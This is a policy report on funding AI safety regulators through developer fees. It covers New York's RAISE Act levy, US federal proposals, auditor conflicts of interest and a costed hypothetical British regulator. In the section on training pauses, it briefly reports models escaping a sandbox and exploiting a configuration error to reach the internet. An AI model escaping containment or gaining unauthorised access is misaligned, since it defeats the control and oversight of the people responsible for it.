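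Public money is most useful for work that firms have reason to dislike, such as research into dangers that could lead to stricter rules. A legal minimum can protect this funding, but a badly designed one can take money from other safety work, as the FDA's appropriations floor did. ONR's separate grant for prosecutions is a simpler solution because it covers only one activity.

If firms that pay the fees lose their veto over performance goals, they can still explain at a public hearing, along with everyone else, which steps cause pointless delays. The regulator or the legislature should then set the goals, and the fees should continue even if firms dislike the result.

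The case for limiting staff moves to industry is weaker than it looks. The bank study found no sign that hopes of an industry job explained leniency. A ban of several years could also deter the specialists a regulator most needs, since few people will give up their best-paid option for a modest public salary. A shorter ban on working for a firm whose application the person recently assessed would probably deter fewer specialists and cover the most worrying cases.

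### Warning signs an auditor could measure

An auditor would need timesheets, decisions and payment records going back several years, preferably including some in which income fell short. The most useful signs are:

- **Income that depends on approval.** The share of fees that the regulator would lose if it refused every pending application.
- **Reliance on a few firms.** The share of income from the two largest payers, and how long the regulator could pay its staff if one stopped paying.
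- **Favourable treatment of lucrative applicants.** Differences in approval rates or waiting times that widen when money is short.
- **Delay after a problem comes to light.** The time between an inspector recording a serious concern and the regulator acting on it, for large payers and for others.
- **Hours that follow the budget.** More time on similar assessments when income is behind forecast, without more serious problems to show for it.
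- **Disappearing free work.** A falling share of inspectors' time spent on advice, research and anything else they cannot charge for.

A regulator that oversees only a dozen firms will make too few decisions for most of these statistics to mean much. It could instead borrow the bank study's idea and have a second team reassess a random sample of cases each year without knowing the first team's conclusions. If the first team is regularly more lenient with the firms that pay the most, the auditor has reason to investigate.

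## Fee funding in AI laws and proposals

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the biggest AI developers to fund the state office that oversees them, through a levy rather than hourly charges. The Act also requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Elsewhere, taxpayers pay for most government oversight of AI, and several American laws and proposals rely on auditors that developers hire.

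### New York's levy

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, gave rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state calls it DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

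New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of those amendments, imposes the levy on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in New York without having a current disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The department divides its costs of running the act among these companies "in pro rata shares". It can include indirect costs, so this is full cost recovery.

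The act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and three developers have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Equal shares would be $4 million each, while shares based on revenue would be $7.2 million, $3.6 million and $1.2 million. If the office counted affiliates' revenue, as the act does for the threshold, a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising would pay more than a specialist AI company with a more dangerous model. The office can make rules to settle this, and it would be wise to do so before sending any bills, given that the European Commission's platform fees were challenged in court.

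Smaller frontier developers do not pay the levy, although they must also report serious incidents and the office must review their reports. The large companies therefore cover some of the cost of overseeing the small ones. This seems a reasonable way to spare newcomers the charge, but revenue is a poor test of who is new. A company could spend billions of dollars on training before it earned $500 million, and it would owe nothing in the meantime. A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

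New York requires a developer to pay before it can operate, but not to get the regulator's permission. The disclosure statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not have to approve it. A developer can publish its safety report on the day it releases a model. The levy covers the cost of administering any obligation in the act, so if legislators added an approval stage, the department could charge for that work without a new funding clause. Hochul is considering additions, including emergency shutdown mechanisms for models that get out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

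The penalties for not paying are unclear. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement, or about $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a company of this size. That fine does not seem to apply to a company that files on time but pays late. Such a company would instead face a charge "equal to the assessments owed", which might mean paying the assessment twice or paying only what it already owed.

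The levy also may not cover enforcement in court, because the funding clause does not mention the attorney general's office, which brings the main civil cases under the act. Penalties in those cases can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If taxpayers fund that unit, New York's approach will resemble the British practice of not charging a firm for its own prosecution.

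### Staffing the New York office

New York's DIGIT needed staff before the funding clause took effect, which is the usual start-up problem for a fee-funded regulator. In September 2026 the state named DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the financial department's existing staff were already working on the act and that more full-time staff would follow.

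The state then opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that did not register.

A financial regulator can check that a safety document is complete, but it needs specialists to judge whether the document is adequate. New York is getting part of that expertise from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so DIGIT can draw on its expertise without waiting for levy income. But donations can run out, and a donor with investments in AI would raise much the same concern about influence as a firm that pays fees. Funding the centre's regular work for DIGIT from the levy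 would be safer, since developers must pay it.

### Public money in Brussels and London

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no supervisory fee for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission can demand documents from them, evaluate their models and fine them, but it pays for this work from public funds. National governments can be charged for using the act's panel of scientific experts, and makers of some high-risk products pay the private bodies that assess them.

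OpenAI falls under the Digital Services Act's fee regime for ChatGPT but pays no equivalent fee for supervision of the underlying model, even though most of the catastrophic risks would arise there.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models. It has no statutory power to license developers or charge them fees. Public funding keeps it free of commercial pressure from the companies, but it depends on them for access to their models, and they could withdraw that access more easily than they could withhold a legally required fee.

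### A licensing body modelled on the FDA

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, wants the United States to create a true permissioning regulator. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, it proposes an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties. The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold
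- a compute licence for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second
- an application licence for anyone building a product on a licensed model

ControlAI suggests that the agency "could be funded through fees from those regulated by it". It says this would align incentives and ensure that the regulator acts promptly, and cites what it calls the FDA's "proven approach to industry partnership". It links to the FDA's programme for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines already on sale. A new AI model is more like a new drug, because the regulator has no earlier approval of the same product to rely on.

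The proposal does not explain how the fees would work, which matters because the evidence of harm at the FDA is stronger for the negotiated deadlines than for the fees. A legislature could copy the fees without the negotiations. If it copied both, developers could regularly bargain over how long the regulator may spend on a model.

ControlAI also wants to ban some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. A company planning to build one would probably not apply for a licence, so the regulator would have to find it without an application fee to fund the search. Annual fees on data centres and licensed developers would be a better source of money. Charging data centres would also add payers beyond the few companies that train the largest models.

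### What Congress might fund

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would give oversight to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model. This looks much like New York's arrangement, and the $10,000 daily penalty clearly covers late payment. But the fee would pay only for running the register of developers.

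The under secretary would have much more expensive work to do. The office would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review incident reports, license private verifiers and decide when a developer needed an extra assessment. The draft appropriates no money for this work, so the office would depend on Congress to fund it separately. The department could easily have enough money to maintain its list of developers but too few engineers to read their reports.

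Under the draft bill, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to show that it had adequate evidence. A permissioning regulator could charge the developer for checking its safety case, but the bill would require the government to gather its own evidence quickly and with public money.

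The bill could also affect New York's levy. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as risk disclosure and incident reporting. Courts would probably have to decide whether "new" includes duties already in force. If they decided that it does, DIGIT would lose much of the work that its levy pays for, and no federal fee would replace the money.

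In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a rival plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, under which government examiners would test models and inspect every covered developer from the start. ARI wants the examiners to have "dedicated funding and hiring authority", possibly through the special pay rules of a national laboratory, but does not say whether developers or taxpayers would pay. The hiring authority is at least as important as the funding, judging by HSE's difficulty in matching ONR's salaries.

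ARI would end the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If fees funded the examiners, their jobs would depend on that renewal, much as jobs at the FDA depend on a renewal every five years. Developers could then lobby to weaken the renewal. Congress could avoid this by letting the safety duties come up for review while the authority to collect fees continued.

A plan reported in July 2026 would instead follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers must join FINRA and fund it through charges that depend on factors such as their revenue, staff and trading. They cannot choose a more lenient regulator, but the industry has seats on FINRA's board, which gives it more direct influence than firms have over HSE or ONR. Neither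 the FRONTIER Act nor ARI's plan adopts this model, and ARI specifically rules out letting private verifiers form a self-regulating body.

| | Developers covered | Who pays for government oversight | Who pays private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue last year | Large developers, for all costs of administering the act | The act requires no audit |
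| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Large developers for registration, with no source named for the rest | Developers |
| ARI | Over 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million spent on training in a year | "Dedicated funding", payer not named | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs |
| ControlAI | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus data centres and application developers | Licence holders, through fees | The plan includes no private auditors |

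### Paying auditors directly

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent safety audits to duties that otherwise resemble California's, The Paypers reported. RAISE Act 2.0 would also require annual outside audits in New York, so developers there would pay both a levy and an auditor. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also involves outside auditors. In California, Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which could help the public see who the auditors are but would not change who pays them.

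The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version. Each large developer would hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework itself was adequate and report at least every six months.

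An auditing firm can pay whatever salaries it needs to attract specialists and can grow without waiting for a legislature or finance ministry. ARI thinks the government can retain enough expertise to examine difficult cases but probably cannot keep up with the volume of work as models and developers multiply. It also thinks no healthy market for AI verifiers exists yet, so a law that relied on them immediately might give the work to barely ready firms.

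### Two kinds of conflict

A fee-funded regulator and a paid auditor both get money from the companies they examine, but the auditor is in a weaker position because its clients can replace it.

Suppose an auditing firm has four AI developers as clients, each paying the same fee. If it criticises one and that client leaves, it loses a quarter of its income. A regulator that divides its costs equally among the same four developers would keep the same income if one left the market, because the other three would each pay a third more. It can therefore be strict with any one developer without risking its income. Its conflict of interest involves the industry as a whole, which might press for lower fees, shorter deadlines or a smaller budget.

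Because there are so few large AI developers, losing even one client could be serious for an auditor. The auditor might also hope to sell the same client other services, such as help writing its safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act would address the most obvious forms of this conflict of interest. Developers could not make a payment depend on the audit's result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Licensed verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide an unfavorable report from the government. A developer could still replace a strict auditor when the contract ended.

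The threat of losing a licence might do more. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep risks acceptably low, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would give verifiers a reason to record their concerns, but the government might discover a verifier's leniency only after a model had done harm. The draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. ARI accepts some protection while government examiners are doing the same work, but would remove it once the public relied mainly on private verifiers. ARI's approach seems better, because a verifier that cannot be sued has less to lose by pleasing its client.

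ARI's other safeguards would weaken the link between developers and their verifiers. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. No verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. In the plan's second phase, however, the developer would still choose its verifier, so the verifier would still have a reason to please the developer even though its pay came from the fund.

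In the third phase, the government would assign a second verifier to examine the same risk area, and a marked difference between the two findings would trigger a review. This resembles the alternating bank examinations that exposed lenient state supervisors in the United States. Paying for two examinations would be expensive for developers, but it would produce evidence of bias that a single audit cannot.

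Even if auditors were paid directly, a regulator would still need funding to license them, check their work and act on what they find. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then need staff who understood the finding well enough to defend an order in court. If Congress had not funded those staff, the warning might achieve very little.

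### Barriers to entry and the power of incumbents

The most common objection to licensing AI is that the cost would burden newcomers most and so protect the leading companies. Developers of free models might never have sales revenue to pay it.

This objection is weak against the levy itself. New York charges only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million share would be less than 0.2% of their revenue. S. 8828 also exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state. The objection is stronger against ControlAI's application licence, which would apply to small companies building on somebody else's model. ControlAI's proposal would automatically approve applications substantially similar to existing ones, but even an automatic licence could require a fee and a form. Charging model developers for application licensing would spare small companies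 the fee.

Private audits may burden newcomers more than a levy would. A legislature can make a levy proportional to revenue, but each company pays the full price of its own audit, and a small developer's model could take nearly as long to examine as a large one's.

The safety duties probably matter more than either charge. If a regulator demands six months of tests, the delay could cost a start-up far more than the fee, and taxpayer funding of the regulator would not reduce that cost. A regulator could reduce the burden by asking for less evidence about less capable models, but a small company that trains a dangerous model should have to meet the same standard as a large one.

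Critics also worry that the leading companies will shape the rules. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Stigler's point about rules that keep out competitors applies to these companies too, though they may sincerely want better safety, or one national law instead of several state laws. ARI responds that developers should contribute their technical knowledge while the government writes the standards.

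Under New York's levy, developers have no formal role in deciding how much the office, DIGIT, spends, and they and the public get little information to check that spending. From 2028 DIGIT must publish an annual report on incidents and model safety, but the act does not require the report to include the office's costs, staff numbers or the basis of each company's share. Publishing this information would make it easier to spot waste and to notice if developers had persuaded the state to keep the office small.

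In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, instead emphasised the leverage that the FDA gets from controlling which drugs reach the market. Companies run expensive trials and hand over the results because they cannot sell a new drug otherwise, so the agency's power produces knowledge that might not exist without it. On this view, the power to refuse approval is a more important part of the FDA model than fee funding, and an AI office with only the fees would lack it. DIGIT can make developers pay fees and publish information, but it cannot make them delay a model's release until they have shown that it is safe.

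## Designing and costing fees for AI permissioning

Suppose Britain created an AI regulator and wanted developers to pay for it. Unlike New York's DIGIT, it could bar a developer from starting a large training run or releasing the finished model until it had accepted the developer's safety case. The regulator, its caseload and the five developers it charges are imaginary, but the starting points for pay and running costs are published British figures.

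### What the regulator would do

Suppose the five developers submit 20 safety cases a year between them, some before training and some before release. Specialists would spend 3,000 hours on each, because they would run their own tests as well as read the developer's argument. That is about three times as many hours as HSE spent on a refinery's safety report. The 3,000 hours is a guess and could be far too high or too low. AI developers don't have the decades of engineering standards that refinery operators can cite, so their cases should take longer to assess. But a developer's fourth case of the year may repeat much of its third, which would reduce the time needed.

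If each specialist records 1,000 hours a year on cases, the regulator needs 60 of them to assess cases. It needs another 60 people for all other work.

| Task | Specialists |
|---|---|
| Assessing safety cases | 60 |
| Inspecting developers between cases, including their security and whether they keep to the conditions of an approval | 20 |
| Research into new dangers, test methods and guidance | 20 |
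| Investigating and responding to incidents | 12 |
| Free advice, registration and looking for unapproved training runs | 8 |

It also needs about 80 managers, lawyers, IT staff and other support staff. That is a slightly higher proportion than at ONR, because a new body would have to build systems that ONR already has.

### What it would cost

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best guide to specialists' pay. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A job advert for the institute, reposted by Jobs Radar, splits pay into a base salary and a technical allowance, and adds an employer pension contribution of 28.97% of the base. If £100,000 of the £145,000 is base salary, the pension contribution would be about £29,000. Employer's social security would add about £21,000,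 bringing the total cost of each senior specialist to about £195,000 a year.

Other staff cost £116,000 each, which is ONR's average. ONR's non-staff costs, such as IT, offices and outside research, are about £44,000 per employee, and the new regulator's are the same.

The cost of computing is much harder to estimate. The AI Security Institute argued in July 2026 that assessments of a model's cyber risks should take the computing budget for the tests into account, because low-budget tests can understate what the model can do. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). For each case, the low estimate allows £250,000 for computing, the middle one £925,000 and the high one £2 million.

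| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 70 at £195,000: £13.7m | 120 at £195,000: £23.4m | 180 at £300,000: £54.0m |
| Other staff at £116,000 | 50: £5.8m | 80: £9.3m | 100: £11.6m |
| Running costs at £44,000 a head | £5.3m | £8.8m | £12.3m |
| Computing for tests | £5.0m | £18.5m | £40.0m |
| Total | about £30m | £60m | about £118m |

The low estimate assumes that specialists can assess a case in half the time. The high estimate assumes that they need 50% more time and that the regulator must pay them much more.

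A rough comparison with the AI Security Institute suggests that £60 million is at least a plausible budget for a body of this kind. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its real cost may be higher, because it lists priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing separately. Its work also differs, since it researches and advises but does not have to approve anything.

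### Five developers, three sets of bills

The five developers have a combined annual revenue of £60 billion, and the largest, Developer A, earns half of it. The regulator spends 4,000 hours a year inspecting each developer, whatever its size, and another 3,000 hours on each case.

Under hourly charges alone, it has 80,000 chargeable hours over which to spread £60 million:

hourly rate = £60m ÷ 80,000 = £750

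This is more than twice HSE's offshore rate, mostly because it has to cover computing, research and the incident team as well as the assessors. Under a turnover levy alone, every developer pays the same percentage of its revenue:

levy = £60m ÷ £60bn = 0.1%

Under the hybrid, the regulator charges £300 an hour for assessing cases. That raises £18 million, enough to cover the 60 assessors, their support staff of about 23, and the running costs for both. A 0.07% levy raises the other £42 million. Part of this pays for computing, which the regulator would probably have to reserve in advance.

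| Developer | Revenue | Cases | Hourly only | Levy only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30bn | 6 | £16.50m | £30.00m | £26.40m |
| B | £20bn | 5 | £14.25m | £20.00m | £18.50m |
| C | £6bn | 4 | £12.00m | £6.00m | £7.80m |
| D | £3bn | 3 | £9.75m | £3.00m | £4.80m |
| E | £1bn | 2 | £7.50m | £1.00m | £2.50m |
| Total | £60bn | 20 | £60.00m | £60.00m | £60.00m |
| Largest payer's share | | | 27.5% | 50% | 44% |

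Hourly charges spread the income most evenly, but they do so by taking 0.75% of Developer E's revenue and 0.055% of A's. The hybrid takes 0.25% of E's revenue and 0.088% of A's. E still pays a larger share of its revenue than A, though it also creates more work for the regulator relative to its size.

### When two developers stop submitting

Developers sometimes stop training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. The company paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted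 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Six months is far longer, and a short pause might delay a submission by only a few weeks. But two developers could plausibly stop together for longer if an incident exposed a weakness they shared. If A and B submitted nothing for half the year, the regulator would lose 16,500 hours of case work and still have to pay its staff.

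| | Hourly only | Levy only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £9.75m | £30.00m | £23.70m |
| B | £8.63m | £20.00m | £16.25m |
| C | £12.00m | £6.00m | £7.80m |
| D | £9.75m | £3.00m | £4.80m |
| E | £7.50m | £1.00m | £2.50m |
| Income | £47.63m | £60.00m | £55.05m |
| Shortfall | £12.37m | none | £4.95m |
| Largest payer's share of income | 25% (C) | 50% (A) | 43% (A) |

The hybrid's shortfall is just under one month's spending, so a small reserve would cover it. Under hourly charges, the regulator loses a fifth of its income, and C, the third-largest developer, becomes its biggest payer. The regulator would have to raise the rate from £750 to about £945 to close the gap. C's bill would then rise by £3.1 million because two of its competitors had stopped training.

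A pause after an incident can also create work for the regulator. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, and had not verified the company's fixes. A regulator would want its own staff to check such fixes, even though the developer would have no new case to pay for at the time. It could charge for the investigation by the hour, as HSE does after a chemical accident, which would reduce the shortfall under hourly charges. The levy would let it start work before anyone had decided who was responsible.

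The hybrid seems the best of the three. A levy alone is steadier, but it gives developers no financial reason to submit clear cases.

### Whether developers could afford it

At about $1.34 to the pound, £60 million is roughly $81 million. That is very little compared with the revenue the two best-known developers have reported.

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its planned share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the 2025 figure, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the later ones. American rules normally require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b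 quarter* gives two figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year.

| Company and period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | Annual accounts, presumably audited |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24bn | Part-year, probably unaudited |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | Part-year, probably unaudited |
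| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10bn | Unaudited, from an unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised at the end of September 2026 | $50bn or $70bn | Unaudited, and the reports disagree |

If OpenAI alone paid the regulator's whole budget, it would spend about 0.2% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would earn enough to cover that budget in less than half a day. Even the £118 million budget would be 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue.

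Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue. A fee capped at a share of profit, like the EU's platform fee, might therefore raise nothing from either company.

The tighter limit is the regulator's authority to spend and hire. Parliament could let it charge £60 million while the Treasury capped its staff at 100 or limited its specialists to ordinary public-sector pay. Under full cost recovery, the regulator would then have to charge less, so the cap would save developers money but save taxpayers nothing. The Treasury might still want a cap, because it controls public spending whoever pays. A drafter should therefore settle the regulator's power to spend fees along with its power to collect them.

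### Relying on so few payers

Under the hybrid, the AI regulator would get 75% of its income from A and B, making it even more dependent on two payers than ONR is. If A left the market or lost its permission, the levy on the other four would double to 0.14% of revenue. The regulator might hesitate to suspend A if it expected the other four to complain.

Charging part of the levy in equal shares would make the regulator's income less concentrated. If developers split half the levy equally, A's total bill would fall to £20.1 million, or 33.5% of the regulator's income. But E's would rise from £2.5 million to about £6.4 million, a large increase to impose on the smallest developer for that benefit.

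ControlAI's plan would also charge cloud companies, but this might help less than it seems. Several of them develop models or invest in developers, so the same corporate group might pay twice.

A reserve deals with the danger more directly. The FDA has to keep at least ten weeks' spending in reserve, which here would be about £11.5 million. That would cover the hybrid's shortfall more than twice over, but would replace A's payments for only about five months. The law could also require developers to pay the levy quarterly in advance, and to keep paying it for the rest of the year if the regulator suspended their permission. Suspending A would then cost the regulator only A's future case fees until the next year's levy, and by then the regulator could have recalculated everyone's share.

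Fast growth also makes each company's share of the levy unstable. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year, so it was probably about $3.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Anthropic's reported growth implies about $1.4 billion for that quarter. If these two were the only payers, OpenAI would pay roughly 70% of a levy based on the 2025 figures and 37% of one based on the 2026 figures. The comparison is imprecise because the companies have calculated revenue differently, which is a reason for the law to define revenue. Issuing provisional bills and correcting them once audited accounts arrived would be more work but much fairer.

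### Paying people who could earn far more

Many of the AI Security Institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, according to The Star. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, so a public body doesn't have to match market pay. It can offer access to unreleased models and work that matters. Checking a developer's paperwork against a statute may appeal to them less than research, so a regulator that wants the same people should probably let them do both.

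The regulator could raise pay by doubling what it spends on each of its 120 specialists. This would add £23.4 million, taking the budget to about £83 million. Developers could afford it, but an assessor costing £390,000 would still earn much less than the best offers from industry. Creating 20 senior posts costing £500,000 each, for the people whose judgement the others rely on, would add only £6.1 million. Other staff might resent it, but the benefit of having a small number of very good assessors would justify some resentment.

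Ministers would have to exempt these posts from normal pay rules. According to the institute's advert, the job is already outside the government's pay framework for digital staff because it needs such deep expertise.

Engineers seconded from developers would bring current knowledge without a large salary bill. They should not assess their own employer's case, and they may not be neutral about its four competitors either. Contractors are easier to screen, but they may also want work from developers. Both secondees and contractors are better suited to narrow technical questions than to the final decision.

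### Money before the first fee

Suppose the regulator spends a year preparing for its first safety case, with an average of 60 specialists and 40 other staff. Staff and running costs come to about £21 million. Computing adds £5 million, and secure systems and offices add £8 million, bringing the start-up cost to £34 million.

A British regulator of advanced AI models could save money by taking over the AI Security Institute's staff and test results, but there is a good argument against doing so. Ritchie, whose essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* calls for such a regulator, takes seriously the concern that companies will share less with the institute if a regulator can use the information against them. He recommends separate bodies with strict limits on what they share. This would duplicate some work but preserve the institute's access to company information.

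A government grant is the simplest way to fund the first year. The sum is small compared with the additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But taxpayers would pay for the grant, and a new minister could cancel it.

Developers would eventually repay a loan through their fees. Repaying £34 million over five years would add £6.8 million a year, or 11%, to those fees before interest. ONR's experience suggests that repayments should start only when the regulator can recover them, which means timing them to the first levy.

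The third possibility is to begin the levy a year before developers need permission. A levy of 0.057% of revenue would cover all the start-up costs without debt. The statute would have to authorise this clearly, because developers would be paying for a regulator that could not yet approve anything, and a successful legal challenge would leave the regulator with staff and no income. A grant for the first year looks safest, with a loan as the fallback if the Treasury insists that developers pay for everything.

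### Small and open-weight developers

One safety case costs a firm £900,000 under the hybrid scheme and £2.25 million under hourly charges alone. For a start-up with £5 million in revenue, even the lower figure is 18% of that revenue. Any relief should reduce the bill without weakening the safety case requirements.

A waiver would do this. If the other developers covered two waived cases a year, the levy would rise by £1.8 million, and A would pay half of that. Parliament would need to authorise the cross-subsidy. Taxpayers could cover the cost instead. That would avoid any argument that established companies were funding their rivals, but the waiver would then depend on a grant every year.

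Letting the start-up pay later would probably be worse, though it sounds fairer. If the start-up owed £900,000 only once its revenue reached £100 million, the regulator would collect the money only if the company succeeded. The regulator would then have a small financial interest in approving the model, much as the US Patent Office had in granting patents.

Open-weight developers publish a trained model's weights (its numerical settings) so that anyone can download and run it. They may earn little from the model directly. They also can't withdraw it once others have copies, so the assessment before release matters more than it does for a model that customers use through a website.

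Several bases for charging are possible:

- The revenue of the developer's whole corporate group would catch a large company that gives away a model to support its other products. It would miss an independent laboratory living on donations or investment.
- The cost of training would catch that laboratory too. If it spent £200 million on one model, the assessment would add 0.45%. Regulators would need to audit the spending, including free or discounted computing.
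- Fees on companies that host the model for paying customers would reach those who profit from it. But those companies may not exist when the developer needs approval, and users can run the model on their own machines.

It seems best to waive fees only for developers whose group revenue and training costs are both low. A developer that can pay for a very large training run can normally pay for someone to check it, and the exceptions, such as a university using public computers, are few enough for taxpayers to cover.

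### Firms based abroad

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Ritchie acknowledges that Britain has limited power to tell them what to do, although it can set conditions for using their models in Britain. A British regulator could therefore require approval for a training run in Britain, but it would have no practical power over a run in Texas until the model was released.

The regulator could make payment a condition of selling access in Britain and require each foreign developer to name a British company that is liable for its bills. It could also take the estimated case fee as a deposit before starting work, which would protect it from bad debts and be a very small sum for a multinational. To collect the levy, it would have to rely mainly on the threat of withdrawing permission to sell.

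A drafter also has to choose whether to base the levy on worldwide or British revenue. If every developer earned 4% of its revenue in Britain, the hybrid's levy could be set at 0.07% of worldwide revenue or 1.75% of British revenue, and every bill would be the same. If that share varied, companies with few British customers would pay less under a levy on British revenue. Such a levy is easier to defend as a price for access to the British market, but multinationals can move revenue between subsidiaries more easily than they can hide their worldwide total. The better choice is probably to use worldwide revenue and exempt companies that earn little in Britain, as Ofcom does.

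Either way, a developer can work out exactly what it would save by leaving. A's £26.4 million bill is small against its £1.2 billion of British revenue, but a developer with £20 million of British revenue and a £2.5 million bill might well decide not to operate in Britain.

Sharing assessments with other countries could lower the bill. ONR is working with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators on common approaches to assessing reactor designs, and with American and European partners to speed up reviews of designs that one country has already examined. AI regulators could similarly accept each other's test results and still make their own decisions. If that saved half the hours on 15 of the 20 cases, the British regulator would need 22,500 fewer hours a year. No other country has an equivalent body yet, so any saving would come in later years.

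These fees would not apply to a foreign laboratory that releases a model online for free and sells nothing in Britain. The regulator would still want to test the model but would have nobody to invoice, so it would have to fund the testing from levy income or public money.

### Work that no single firm causes

The 20 research specialists cost £4.8 million a year including running costs, and the 12 on the incident team cost £2.9 million. Under the hybrid, the levy pays for both. One advantage is that the funding is automatic, so the regulator doesn't have to persuade a minister each year that an unfamiliar danger deserves study, and developers couldn't withhold their share.

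A grant for research would weaken the industry's claim to influence the programme and reduce the levy by about 11%, but it would be the first thing cut in a spending round. It might be prudent to split the cost, with the levy paying for a minimum team and the grant enlarging it.

Developers can also contribute in kind. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new public biosecurity laboratory. That is more than three times the imaginary regulator's annual budget, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. Credits are useful for research, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the same companies' models would do better with a legal right to test those models free of charge than with donated credits.

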